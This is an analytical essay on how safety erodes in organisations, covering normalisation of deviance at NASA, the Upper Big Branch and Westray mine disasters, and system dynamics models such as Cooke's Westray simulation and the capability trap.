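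Normalisation of deviance can look like an excuse for management, and some of the record supports that complaint. Marshall's engineers had called the joint unacceptable before the shuttle first flew. The commission said that as the problem grew worse, NASA minimised it in management briefings and reports. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, who headed the shuttle programme in Washington, knew of the launch constraint or the six waivers. According to the Los Angeles Times, the commission said that NASA missed trends because people ignored elementary rules, which directly contradicts Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

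Vaughan's evidence counts against deliberate wrongdoing, but a manager who should have known better is still at fault. Vaughan herself writes that punishment is appropriate and that people must answer for actions that cause harm. She also traces part of the cause to people above Mulloy and Reinartz, including the NASA leaders, members of Congress and administration officials who had agreed to build a shuttle that had to cover its own costs.

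Vaughan argues that senior people did not intervene because of what she calls structural secrecy. The shuttle had some 60 million parts, and reviewers depended on what each work group told them. That explains how officials in Washington could miss a trend in one joint. It explains Reinartz's decision less well, because a colleague had just recommended the opposite. If the rules did allow a project manager to waive a constraint six times without the programme's leaders hearing of it, the rules were defective, and somebody was responsible for them.

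Her stronger, practical reply is that if an agency punishes or replaces the people involved but leaves the pressures and the reporting structure the same, their successors will tend to make the same choices. She published that argument in 1998, and the loss of a second shuttle five years later gave it some support.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the front edge of a wing. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the vehicle. Yet according to Sedlar and colleagues' summary, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA had originally classed foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, but months before the accident it downgraded a new case to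 an "action item".

Much of the Challenger pattern had returned under different managers by the time of Columbia's final flight in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also described pressure to complete a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. Its recommendations included an independent technical authority outside the shuttle programme, with the power to set and waive technical requirements.

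The board's report is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked with the board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents. The classification records are better evidence, since NASA made them before the accident. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of anomalies reported on shuttle missions fell over time before each disaster. The researchers who made that count thought people had probably stopped reporting familiar problems, rather than solved them.

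### A review of 33 studies

Sedlar and colleagues wanted to know whether the concept of normalisation of deviance holds outside NASA. In February 2021 they searched four databases for papers on it or on normalisation of risk, and found 147 after removing duplicates. They kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries and left out papers that discussed only the shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare. Nine covered chemicals, nuclear power, oil and gas and other process industries, and the other ten covered fields including aviation, rail, firefighting and food processing.

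One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven factors. Production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces are organisational factors. The other three are the absence of bad consequences, the quality of the response to early warnings, and "risk normalisation", in which people lose their sense of a danger they live with. All seven appeared in each of the main groups of industries, but not equally often. Risk normalisation came up in eight of the nine papers on process industries but only three of the 14 on healthcare, 11 of which mentioned production pressure.

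The short cuts described in the papers can be ordinary. Anaesthetists disconnect a patient's monitors before the operation ends so that the room is free sooner. Train drivers who spend whole journeys passing caution signals stop treating them as warnings. Sedlar and colleagues also report, as Rasmussen had expected, that a new safeguard can encourage short cuts, because people feel protected and use the added margin to work faster.

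The review shows that researchers in many industries have found the concept useful, but it cannot show how often normalisation happens or how often it ends in an accident. The search terms selected papers that already used the concept. Most of the papers were conceptual articles or relied on accident reports and other secondary data. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers' quality, and they describe their model as preliminary and untested.

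### Upper Big Branch

The explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010 is a harder case, because people there knew they were breaking the law. A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine.

Investigators for the state's governor and for the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration largely agreed on the physical cause. A cutting machine with worn bits and faulty water sprays ignited a small amount of methane, and the flame set off coal dust that had built up along the tunnels. Mines prevent this by spreading crushed limestone, which stops coal dust from burning, but Upper Big Branch had not spread enough. Both investigations rejected Massey's explanation that a sudden natural inflow of gas was to blame.

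The federal investigators found that the mine kept two sets of books. Supervisors recorded hazards in an internal production and maintenance book, but left some of them out of the examination book that the law required and inspectors read. When inspectors arrived, surface staff warned the crews underground, which is a federal crime. The investigators also found that managers intimidated miners who might have complained.

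In a 2005 memo, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, told his mine superintendents to "run coal" and ignore any request to do other work, such as building ventilation structures, because coal paid the bills.

Several people went to prison. A jury convicted the mine's security chief of lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. A former superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and admitted warning of inspections, having records falsified and having a methane monitor disabled. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced him to a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of felony charges that included making false statements to investors. Prosecutors did not charge him with causing the explosion, so his conviction does not establish that his conduct led to the deaths.

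The governor's panel nevertheless used Vaughan's concept, concluding that failure on this scale made sense only in a culture where wrongdoing had become acceptable. That may well describe how miners and foremen came to work amid coal dust every day. It fits the warnings and the second set of books poorly, because people who believed conditions were acceptable would have had little reason to hide them from an inspector.

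Both explanations can be true of the same mine, and even of the same person. Vaughan discusses a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of heavy electrical equipment, in which executives knew that they were breaking the law but were following the norms of their industry. Normalisation in this broader sense, where people still know that the breach is illegal, makes a violation easier to commit but does not show that it was an innocent mistake.

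### Different evidence, different remedies

Investigators can often distinguish normalised deviance from knowing violation by examining the records. Where people have normalised a hazard, the files tend to discuss it openly and to contain a series of analyses that each start from the previous decision. NASA's files on the O-rings followed this pattern, and Vaughan could reconstruct the decisions from 1977 onwards because engineers had written them down. Knowing violation tends to leave signs of concealment, such as falsified entries, disabled instruments and tip-offs about inspections. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence, because a careful violator may leave none. Managers who have normalised a hazard may also play it down to their superiors.

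Heavier penalties suit knowing violation. If a company has worked out that fines cost less than compliance, larger fines or a real risk of prison can make compliance the better choice. Unannounced inspections and protection for workers who report violations can also do this, because they raise the chance of getting caught. Blankenship's year in prison was the maximum for the misdemeanour, which made it a weak deterrent for the head of a large coal company.

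Penalties do much less to curb normalisation, because people who think they are complying do not expect to be penalised. Vaughan adds that a fine can make matters worse by leaving an organisation with less money and more pressure to produce. She suggests that regulators require senior managers to match their goals to their resources. She also favours frequent on-site inspections, since outsiders may question what staff take for granted. At NASA, an outsider with the authority to stop a launch could have compared the 1985 flights with the original expectation that no gas would reach the O-rings.

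An organisation can have both normalised deviance and knowing violation, and a remedy for one may fail against the other. Vaughan acknowledged that frequent visits could lead some employees to hide violations more carefully. Federal inspectors visited Upper Big Branch often and cited it for hundreds of violations, while staff used radios and telephones to warn crews that inspectors were coming. An inspector there also needed to compare the official examination book with the one the mine kept for itself.

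## The Westray mine disaster as a feedback model

Westray, a coal mine in Pictou County, Nova Scotia, exploded at 5:20 a.m. on 9 May 1992, killing the 26 miners underground. As at Upper Big Branch 18 years later, a cutting machine ignited methane, and the flame set off coal dust that the company had not made safe with crushed stone. David Cooke, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary and former safety director of a chemical company, built a simulation of the disaster to study how production pressure erodes safety. Rasmussen had described cost pressure as a steady push on an organisation, but in Cooke's model the pressure grows as safety fails, because accidents reduce output and managers respond by pushing harder for coal.

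### A mine behind schedule

Public money and political support kept the project alive, according to *The Westray Story* (Richard, 1997), the report of the public inquiry. Curragh Resources, the mine's owner, invested little of its own money. In September 1988 it agreed to supply coal to a new power station nearby, at 700,000 tonnes a year for 15 years according to a later report in the trade paper The Northern Miner. The same day, Donald Cameron, the province's industry minister, promised Curragh a $12 million loan and a take-or-pay agreement, under which the province would pay for 275,000 tonnes a year whether or not it needed the coal. The cabinet did not approve the take-or-pay agreement until two years later. The federal government guaranteed a further loan of about $85 million.

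The take-or-pay agreement gave Curragh a reason to hurry. The company could use it in a given year only if it had shown beforehand that the mine was capable of full production, according to the inquiry findings published by the Government of Nova Scotia. Cameron had relied on Curragh's word that it would never use the agreement, but Curragh asked for more time to qualify, presumably to reach full production first.

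Work at the Westray mine stopped in July 1989 for lack of funding, and when it fully resumed in autumn 1990, coal was due at the power station in less than a year. *Organization and Management at Westray*, a chapter of the Westray Mine Public Inquiry's report, describes what followed. In April 1991 the company took over the tunnelling from a contractor and stopped reinforcing the tunnels with sprayed concrete. It also abandoned the original layout to reach coal sooner, despite concerns about the roof and the quality of the coal on the new route. Both concerns proved right. The company missed its 1991 coal commitments and put the mine up for sale that November.

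### Gas, dust and a safety award

As the mine split into two working sections, it no longer had enough experienced coal miners to put one in every group. Managers promoted people with little coal experience to supervise the others, and nobody trained the miners to recognise a dangerous roof. In May 1991 a large area of roof collapsed and narrowly missed several men. Some miners had seen it moving and retreated against a supervisor's orders. The manager angrily dismissed their concerns and implied that their jobs were at risk.

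The company left stonedusting, the spreading of crushed stone, to volunteers working overtime after 12-hour shifts, though it had the mine cleaned and stonedusted for the official opening in September 1991. The cutting machines had methane detectors that shut them off when gas built up, but people tampered with the detectors to keep production going. Richard did not find that the tampering caused the explosion.

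In late March 1992, roof collapses forced miners out of a section called Southwest 1, which the company left unsealed. An inspector measured up to 4% methane coming out of it. The law required workers to withdraw above 2.5%, and methane becomes explosive at about 5%. The inspector let the company decide how to deal with the gas.

On 28 April the mine's manager and Eugene Johnson, a miner chosen by lot, accepted a national award in Montreal for the best safety record among Canadian mines. The judges had relied on company records of lost working time and a recommendation from the province's chief inspector. The next day inspectors ordered Westray to clean up or treat its coal dust immediately. One of them returned to the mine on 6 May but did not follow up the order. Johnson was among the men who died there on 9 May.

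In his conclusion, also published by the Government of Nova Scotia, Richard wrote, "Management failed, the inspectorate failed, and the mine blew up." He found that the sparks would have faded harmlessly if the mine had had adequate ventilation, dust treatment and training, and managers who valued safety.

### Stocks, flows and loops

*System Dynamics Review* published Cooke's paper in 2003. Like the model that Morrison and Wears made from Rasmussen's diagram, his model uses system dynamics, which represents an organisation as stocks and flows. The mine's capacity, in tonnes a week, is a stock, and its flows are investment, which raises it, and losses from roof falls, which lower it. The number of miners is another stock, which rises with hiring and falls with resignations. Cooke also treats attitudes as stocks, so management's commitment to safety and the miners' personal commitment both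 rise and fall gradually.

The model has four subsystems. The production subsystem compares orders with output and sets a weekly goal. The mine capacity and human resources subsystems determine how much coal the mine can dig. The safety subsystem derives the rate of incidents, which Cooke defines as unplanned events whether or not they do harm, from managers' and miners' commitment to safety.

A reinforcing loop is a cycle in which a change produces more of the same change. Cooke calls the most important one at Westray "production priority over safety". An incident damages the mine, so output falls and unfilled orders pile up. Managers push harder for coal and give less attention to safety, so they correct fewer unsafe conditions and more incidents follow. The same loop can also make the mine safer, since fewer incidents mean less lost output and more time for safety.

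Two other reinforcing loops involve the workforce. As incidents rise, experienced miners leave, and the novices who replace them dig less coal and take more risks. Managers with little commitment to safety also provide less training, which keeps the novices inexperienced. Cooke cites a count from late 1991 that found only 15 of Westray's 70 miners held certificates to work in a coal mine.

In a balancing loop, a change produces a response that opposes it. Several such loops should stop the decline. When incidents rise above normal, managers provide more training and pay more attention to safety, if only because accidents are expensive. Miners take fewer risks because they could be hurt. The company can also relieve the pressure by hiring and investing in new capacity, although the model allows 52 weeks to close a capacity gap.

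The record at Westray suggests why the miners' feedback loop was weak. The inquiry found that electricians and mechanics had learned not to put safety concerns in writing, because managers ignored the concerns or made life unpleasant for whoever raised them. When the miner Carl Guptill complained to the Department of Labour, officials revealed his name to the company and investigated only some of his complaints. Working carefully did not give miners any influence over the ventilation.

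Management's feedback loop depends on incidents, so managers relax when the number of incidents falls below normal. Cooke identifies this weakness with Reason's "unrocked boat".

### How commitment falls in the equations

Both kinds of commitment start at 80%, which the model treats as normal. "Relative" in the equations means divided by the normal value.

- Target management commitment = current commitment × (relative incident rate)^0.4 ÷ (relative drive to produce)^0.4
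- Weekly change in management commitment = (target − current commitment) ÷ 13
- Unsafe conditions = 1 ÷ relative management commitment
- Risky behaviour = 1 ÷ relative personal commitment
- Incident rate = normal incident rate × (unsafe conditions + risky behaviour) ÷ 2

Miners' commitment follows a similar rule. It rises with incidents and experience, and it follows management's commitment after a delay.

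The exponent on the drive to produce sets how far managers let production pressure override safety. At zero, a backlog of orders has no effect on their commitment to safety. At 1, doubling the drive to produce halves the target for that commitment, and at Cooke's usual value of 0.4, the same doubling lowers the target by about a quarter.

If the mine falls 13,200 tonnes behind, it owes 2.4 weeks of orders at the model's rate of 5,500 tonnes a week. Trying to catch up in eight weeks adds 1,650 tonnes to the weekly goal, which raises the drive to produce to 30% above normal. If that drive stays constant and incidents stay at their normal rate, an exponent of 0.4 sets the target for commitment at about 90% of its current level. Commitment starts at 80%, so the first target is 72%, and managers close one-thirteenth of the gap in the first week.

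The target is always about 90% of current commitment, so it falls as commitment falls. If it stayed at 72%, commitment would settle there. Instead the losses compound, and commitment halves to 40% in about 90 weeks, although the pressure never increases. The equation resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, where each decision became the standard for judging the next. With an exponent of 0.01, commitment would still be above 78% after 90 weeks.

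In the full model, incidents rise above their normal rate because falling commitment produces more of them. Since incidents and production pressure have the same exponent, incidents must run 30% above normal before the first decline stops. If miners' commitment has fallen in step with management's, the decline stops when both are down to about 62%. If the miners are as careful as before, it stops only when management's commitment has fallen to 50%. Management's commitment then holds steady, and recovers if incidents rise further or the pressure eases.

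### Five simulations

Cooke ran four main scenarios and an intermediate version of the fourth. The exponent in the table applies to the drive to produce.

| Scenario | Incidents and losses | Exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents | None | 0.4 | Production, stocks of coal and orders stay constant |
| Normal losses | One incident a week, each costing 1% of capacity | 0.4 | The backlog is back to normal within two years, but incidents and commitment go on fluctuating for years |
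| High losses | Four a week, each costing 5% | 0.4 | Capacity falls to a third within a year, commitment collapses and incidents grow exponentially |
| High losses, weaker priority on production | Four a week, each costing 5% | 0.3 | Incidents swing between 15 and 50 a week, in cycles of about 150 weeks |
| Safety first | Four a week, each costing 5% | 0.01 | Incidents stay under control and return to four a week after about 900 weeks |

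With normal losses, the rate of incidents peaks at about week 100. Management's commitment then rises strongly, but incidents can take up to 50 weeks after that commitment peaks to reach their lowest point. Miners' commitment peaks a year after management's, a delay Cooke compares to workers waiting to see whether a safety campaign is serious. Someone judging the campaign by its first few months of incident figures could easily conclude that it had failed.

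When losses are high, managers at first train the new miners and restore their average experience. After about week 25, miners' falling commitment begins to undo the gain, and managers, whose commitment has also fallen, provide less training. They hire more novices to make up for the lost output, so more people are underground as the danger increases. Cooke stopped this run at 100 weeks because incidents would otherwise have kept growing until the simulation failed. He compared that failure to the mine exploding once incidents passed a critical level.

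A calculation from his equations shows why a small exponent makes so much difference. The normal backlog is four weeks of orders. If it grows to a year's worth and managers try to clear the excess in eight weeks, they set a production goal of seven times normal orders. The mine cannot dig nearly that much, but production pressure in the model depends on the goal. With an exponent of 0.4, incidents must reach seven times their normal rate before management's commitment stops falling. At 0.3 they must reach about 4.3 times normal, or 17 a week in the high-loss case, and at 0.01 they need to rise only 5%.

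With safety put first in the model, capacity still fell steeply, and investment took about 30 years to restore it. Cooke accepted that the owners would probably have abandoned such a mine long before then, but he claimed they could have run it safely until they closed it.

One of his tests also shows how much the model relies on accidents to keep managers attentive. He started the simulated mine with a single miner and no incidents. Managers fell behind on orders, hired quickly, trained hardly anyone, and ended up needing 85 miners. When he added one incident every ten weeks, managers provided training and the mine needed only 69.

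### How well the model fits Westray

Cooke chose the exponents and most of the delays because they seemed reasonable or were typical of other industries, and he warned that many of the relationships were untested. He also reported that his students usually drew a similar set of causes when he gave them the Westray case, but they already knew how it ended, so their agreement is weak support for the model. Anyone trying to reproduce the results from the 2002 draft would have to guess one of the delays because the draft lists no value for it. The draft also gives new miners 50 weeks of experience in the text and 100 in the equations.

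The normal and high-loss scenarios give production the same priority, with an exponent of 0.4, but incidents destroy 1% of capacity a week in the first and 20% in the second. The mine recovers under normal losses, so the runs do not show that putting production first is enough to destroy a mine. Without new investment, the higher rate would remove more than half the mine's capacity in four weeks. Cooke called these assumptions extreme but expected that they described Westray. The inquiry found major roof falls week after week and the loss of an entire section, but neither it nor Cooke gives capacity figures that could confirm a decline on that scale.

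The high-loss scenario also treats four incidents a week as normal. Managers in the model respond only to departures from normal, so they don't react to this high starting rate. People at a dangerous mine may well get used to frequent incidents in this way, but here it is an assumption built into the run, and it weakens the balancing loops from the beginning.

Cooke infers the explosion from the runaway growth in incidents. The model does not simulate it, and he does not say what rate of incidents would cause it. With a weaker priority on production (an exponent of 0.3), the growth stops, but incidents still reach 50 a week. His graph of the runaway case ends at week 100, and its scale goes up to only 20 incidents a week. If a high enough rate of incidents makes an explosion inevitable, the mine with the weaker priority on production might well have exploded too.

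A more serious problem is that the model combines every kind of incident into one rate, so costly incidents eventually make managers safer in every respect. At Westray, the costly incidents were roof falls, and they seem to have drawn managers' attention away from the methane and dust that killed people. Roof falls stopped work, so managers spent a great deal of effort on them, with consultants and a task force. Methane and dust interrupted production much less, as long as people ignored the rules about them. Richard found that managers attended only to safety problems that directly interfered with producing coal, and that their preoccupation with the roof probably contributed significantly to the disaster by diverting attention from other hazards.

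Cooke acknowledged that he had left out geology and the production bonus, and suggested that other variables could stand in for them. For geology he proposed unsafe conditions, but in his equation these depend only on management's commitment. A gassy seam in the model is therefore no more dangerous than a safe one if the managers are equally committed. The difference would have to enter through the normal incident rate, which he set by hand. The bonus may have mattered less than the rest of the pressure, because miners met its quotas in only one month, but Richard still found that paying solely for output was not conducive to safety.

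The model's orders are also too low. Cooke described the take-or-pay agreement as a contract with the power company and set orders at 5,500 tonnes a week, close to the 275,000 tonnes a year the province had promised to buy. The power company's own contract, as The Northern Miner reported it, was for about 13,500 tonnes a week. The real pressure to produce could therefore have been much greater than in the simulation.

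Westray is also an awkward example of erosion, because its safety system may never have worked. The model starts with a normal commitment to safety, which then falls. Richard found that managers had neglected training from the outset and that nobody promoted or enforced the safety policy in the employee handbook. Some protections did decline. The company stopped spraying concrete on the tunnels and ran short of experienced miners. But much of the gap between the documents and actual practice existed from the start.

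The simulation is better evidence for a general mechanism than for what happened at Westray. It shows that if lost output increases production pressure, and managers partly give in, a mine can get steadily more dangerous without anyone deciding to abandon safety. It also shows that delays can make a real improvement look like a failure for a year or more. Investigators could test for the mechanism at other companies by checking whether safety spending falls or rises after accidents that reduce output.

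### Who decides what counts as a cause

Cooke drew the boundary of his model around the mine and the company's management. He treated the contract as a fixed number set outside the model and left out the regulators, although he discussed them and the politicians in his text. Eric Tucker, a law professor in Toronto, would call that boundary a political choice. In *The Westray Mine Disaster and its Aftermath* (1995), written two years before Richard reported, he argued that explanations of the disaster were political in three ways.

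People use explanations of an accident to assign or avoid blame. Two days after the explosion, a Curragh executive said that "Nature cannot always be controlled". Tucker compared this with the old habit of blaming accidents on careless workers, and said both explanations excuse employers and governments. He expected someone to blame the miners in the legal proceedings. Nova Scotia Labour and Workforce Development's *The Westray Story*, which reproduces Richard's summary, reports that the mine's manager had already blamed them in the press, and that Cameron gave the same explanation in his testimony. The United Steelworkers union replied in its *Written Submissions* to the inquiry that a spark would have been insignificant in a properly run mine. Richard agreed that the mine would have exploded even without the miners' unsafe practices.

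In Tucker's view, causes are also political, because every event has many of them and people have to decide which ones matter. Their choice depends on what they want to achieve and what they are willing to change. Someone who regards the existing economic system as necessary will look for ways to protect workers within it and will not count the system as a cause. Tucker thought that anyone whose only goal was to protect workers had to include the economy of Atlantic Canada and Pictou County, where jobs were scarce, among the causes.

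His third argument concerned the forums in which officials decide such questions. A criminal trial decides whether particular defendants are guilty, which leaves little room to consider the regional economy. Prosecutors charged Curragh and two of its managers, without lasting success, and Canada later reformed its criminal law, as a later section explains. Tucker expected a public inquiry to have more room to consider wider causes, but doubted that any official response would address them.

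Richard's inquiry went further than Tucker had feared. It examined the politicians and found that both regulators had failed. The Department of Natural Resources approved mine plans, the Department of Labour inspected the mine, and each assumed that the other was filling the gaps between them. In December 1991 Natural Resources suggested that the company's departures from its approved plan could threaten its mining permit, but it backed down by the end of the month. It later helped Westray open a surface mine to meet its coal commitments, so it could hardly act as an independent check on the company.

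Local dependence on the mine affected the workers too. Gordon Walsh, who survived the disaster, told OHS Canada that everyone from miners to politicians badly wanted the promised 15 years of work, and that the miners accepted unsafe conditions and adapted to them. His account supports Tucker's view that the economy was one of the causes, but it does not show how much the economy mattered, since many mines in poor regions have not exploded. Richard found no evidence that Cameron's staff ever told him the mine was unsafe.

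The remedy depends on which causes are chosen. Cooke wanted senior managers and the board of directors to put safety first, which in his model means lowering the exponent. But the model includes no reason for them to do so. Its managers give way to a backlog in every run where they are free to, and only a rise in incidents makes them change course under pressure. Richard gave the regulator the job of maintaining the balance between production and safety. That would add a restraint missing from Cooke's equations, provided the regulator's own commitment did not weaken when the mine fell behind on its orders.

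## Other feedback models: deferred maintenance, overload and lost lessons

In Cooke's Westray model, accidents reduce the mine's output, and managers push harder for coal to make up the loss. Safeguards can also decay in an organisation that has had no accidents. Other feedback models cover neglected maintenance, overloaded staff, misplaced confidence and forgotten lessons.

### The capability trap

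The model of neglected maintenance came from research on company performance, not safety. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why so few improvement programmes produce significant results, even though the methods clearly work in some companies. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors.

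In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, which is how much each hour produces. Capability is a stock that rises with maintenance, training and the removal of defects, and falls as machines wear and procedures go out of date. Managers who miss a target can close the gap through either of two balancing loops. They can make people work longer or faster, which helps at once but only while the extra effort lasts. Or they can have people improve the process, which raises the output of every later hour but takes a few months for simple machinery and can take years for product development.

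Overtime has limits, so people under pressure start taking hours from maintenance and improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the Shortcuts loop. Output rises immediately, because a machine seldom breaks down on the day someone skips its service. Capability falls later, which makes the target harder to meet and leaves even less time for maintenance. This reinforcing loop can also help an organisation, since a better process frees time for further improvement, but it made things worse in most of the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied. People there were in a capability trap. To meet the current target, they worked harder and skipped the maintenance, training or improvement that later output needed.

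Suppose a plant has 1,000 staff hours a week and spends 100 of them on maintenance. Each of the other 900 hours produces 10 units. The manager moves 80 hours a week from maintenance to production. Output per hour stays at 10 units for eight weeks, then falls by 0.1 units each week.

| Week | Units per production hour | Weekly output | Running total compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10.0 | 9,000 | – |
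| 8 | 10.0 | 9,800 | +6,400 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 9,016 | +9,272 |
| 26 | 8.2 | 8,036 | +4,042 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 7,644 | −794 |

After six months the plant is still 1.7% ahead on total output, although it now produces 11% less each week than before the cut. If the manager restores the lost maintenance at that point, weekly output drops at once from 8,036 units to 7,380. Moving the remaining 20 maintenance hours into production would instead raise it to 8,200. A manager who must meet this week's target therefore has a reason to cut maintenance again.

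Anyone who looked only at the first four months after the original cut would have concluded that it raised output. In a companion paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman followed one firm's attempt to improve two of its core processes. They concluded that success depended on how managers explained poor performance, and on the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the benefit. The manager in the example might blame the later decline on careless workers and supervise them more closely. Output would probably rise for a while, which would seem to confirm that the workers were to blame, but the machines would keep wearing out.

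The trap is probably worse for safety equipment. Neglecting a production machine eventually reduces output, which gives managers some warning, but neglecting a relief valve or gas alarm doesn't affect output until someone needs it. If the 80 hours in the example had come from testing alarms, weekly output could have stayed at 9,800 units for years. This extends the model by analogy, because Repenning and Sterman were explaining yields and breakdowns, not accidents. They saw the same dynamics in almost every organisation they studied, but those cases cannot show how common the trap is elsewhere. The successful companies they describe often escaped it by reserving the hours they saved through improvement for more improvement.

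### Overload from ordinary interruptions

The capability trap takes months or years to develop, but the collapse that Rudolph and Repenning modelled in *Disaster Dynamics* (2002) takes minutes. They asked how an organisation copes with a continuing stream of familiar interruptions. According to *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, by Shire, Jun and Robinson, Rudolph and Repenning found that a build-up of mundane events can push an organisation past a tipping point, after which its performance falls so quickly that disaster is almost inevitable.

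A tipping point of this kind can arise if people work faster under mild pressure but slow down when they have too much to deal with. Suppose a control-room crew clears problems fastest when ten are waiting, at 25 an hour, and more slowly when the queue is shorter or longer. With 20 waiting, the crew is so overwhelmed that it clears none. (The invented rule is that with Q problems waiting, the crew clears Q × (20 − Q) ÷ 4 an hour.)

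If 16 new problems arrive each hour, the queue settles at four. The crew can recover from a sudden burst as long as the queue stays below 16, which leaves room for nearly 12 extra problems. At 24 arrivals an hour, the queue settles at eight, and the crew loses control once the queue passes 12. Five extra routine problems at once are then enough, so an investigator looking for an extraordinary trigger would not find one.

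With the same numbers, the queue takes about three times as long to return to normal after a small disturbance at 24 arrivals an hour as at 16, so a crew that takes longer and longer to catch up may be close to the limit. A supervisor who acts early can still help the crew recover by diverting routine work. A queue of 14, for example, would grow at 24 arrivals an hour but shrink if enough work were diverted to bring arrivals down to 16.

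The tipping point depends on the assumption that overloaded people slow down. A crew that could always clear 25 problems an hour would eventually work off any queue if 24 new problems arrived each hour. Goh, Love and Lo note in *System Dynamics Analysis of Organizational Accidents* that Rudolph and Repenning built their model from existing literature and theories and did not apply it directly to an accident. The model shows that ordinary events could be enough to cause a disaster, but not how many disasters began that way.

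### How added protection can weaken protection

People can also come to believe that they are safer than they are, unlike the overloaded crew, which knows it is in trouble. Goh, Love and colleagues (2012) studied this problem in *Organizational Accidents*, using the case of a fatal rock fall in Tasmania, Australia. Their model links production pressure to the risk people tolerate, the safety margin they think they have and the effort they put into protection. They found that a strong focus on production can start a vicious circle in which people judge risk less and less accurately, and that more effort on protection can, paradoxically, leave an organisation less protected.

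The most likely explanation of the paradox is that people misjudge their margin of safety. Suppose a mine has several small rock falls and installs stronger roof supports. The falls stop, and people conclude that the ground is safe. Managers then inspect it less often or send crews into areas they would previously have avoided. If people used up only the margin that the supports had added, the mine would be as safe as it was before the supports were installed, as Rasmussen expected. It would become less safe if they overestimated what the supports can do, or kept relaxing their precautions for as long as nothing fell.

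Added safeguards can also be hard to maintain. In *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, Hoffman and Wilkinson examined two offshore oil-well blowouts a few months apart, Montara in the Timor Sea and Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. The technical causes were very similar, but by chance nobody died at Montara. BP, Transocean and Atlas, companies involved in the blowouts, all had safety management systems. Hoffman and Wilkinson divide an organisation's barriers against accidents into those that work, those that staff know are broken, and those that have broken without anyone noticing, which go unrepaired until someone does. They argue that beyond some number, extra barriers reduce safety by making the whole system more complex.

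A rough calculation suggests that this threshold can be quite high. Suppose each hazard has two barriers, each barrier breaks about once in five years, and inspectors take three months on average to find the fault. At any time, about 5% of barriers have undetected faults, and both barriers for a given hazard are broken about one time in 400. If the company adds a third barrier for each hazard but hires no more inspectors, so that faults take 4.5 months on average to find, the share of barriers with undetected faults rises to about 7.5%. But all three barriers for a given hazard are broken at once only about one time in 2,400.

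The third barrier would make matters worse only if the share of undetected faults rose to nearly 14%. The calculation assumes that barriers fail independently, but production pressure can make them fail together. Even so, a new safeguard has to weaken the old ones a lot before it does net harm. Hoffman and Wilkinson described their conclusions as preliminary, and their argument better supports inspecting existing barriers than refusing new ones.

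Safety campaigns may have a similar side effect. Minami and Madnick, whose study of combat vehicle accidents Shire and colleagues summarise, argued that short-term efforts to impose safe behaviour on soldiers would make them more tired and complacent in the long run.

### Reporting incidents and forgetting the lessons

An organisation that investigates minor incidents should be able to correct false confidence before a major accident. In June 1997 a drive shaft blew out of a valve at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, and released flammable gas that exploded. Valves of this kind had failed similarly several times before, at Deer Park and other Shell sites, but federal investigators found that the company had not adequately identified, shared and acted on the lessons. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) uses the case to argue for a formal incident-learning system, which he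 then adds to his model of the Westray mine.

In the new model, workers report incidents, investigators draw lessons from them and managers apply the lessons. The main rules are:

- Lessons gained each week = number of incidents × quality of investigations, after a delay of about 6 weeks
- Lessons forgotten each week = 10% of those the organisation holds
- Corrective action = lessons held × the share that managers apply
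- Severity of incidents = 1 ÷ corrective action, after a delay of about 16 weeks

These rules form a balancing loop. When losses rise above an acceptable level, the organisation investigates more thoroughly, learns more and makes later incidents less severe. But at the assumed rate of forgetting, half the lessons are lost in about seven weeks unless new ones replace them. In Cooke's test of 50 weeks without incidents, the lessons almost disappeared and the potential severity of the next incident rose exponentially. One incident a week was then enough to restore the lessons.

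Production pressure weakens this loop at two points. Workers who are less committed to safety report a smaller share of incidents, and managers who are less committed apply a smaller share of the lessons. In the original Westray model, production pressure reduced the commitment of both groups. If each share fell from 100% to 50% and investigators worked as well as before, corrective action would fall to a quarter of its previous level and incidents would become four times as severe.

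With the learning system, the simulated mine no longer went into a runaway decline. Its losses fell sharply and stayed low, its managers became more committed to safety, and it had fewer incidents. Cooke reported that even a weak learning system was better than none.

Much of that result follows from his assumptions. When Cooke added the learning system, he also made commitment to safety respond to losses, not just to the number of incidents, so the improvement may not come entirely from learning. The model also assumes that corrective action always works and that the mine never runs short of investigators. A real mine behind on its orders might well move investigators to production. Citing Rudolph and Repenning, Cooke warned that too many incidents could overload a learning system and make it collapse.

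In Cooke's model, a rise in reported incidents can be a good sign. Total losses are the number of incidents multiplied by their average severity, so an organisation can report more incidents and still lose less. Cooke cites Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of nursing units, in which the better-performing units reported more errors. He also warns that a bonus for a month without injuries discourages reporting, and that company lawyers may oppose keeping incident reports that could become evidence in court.

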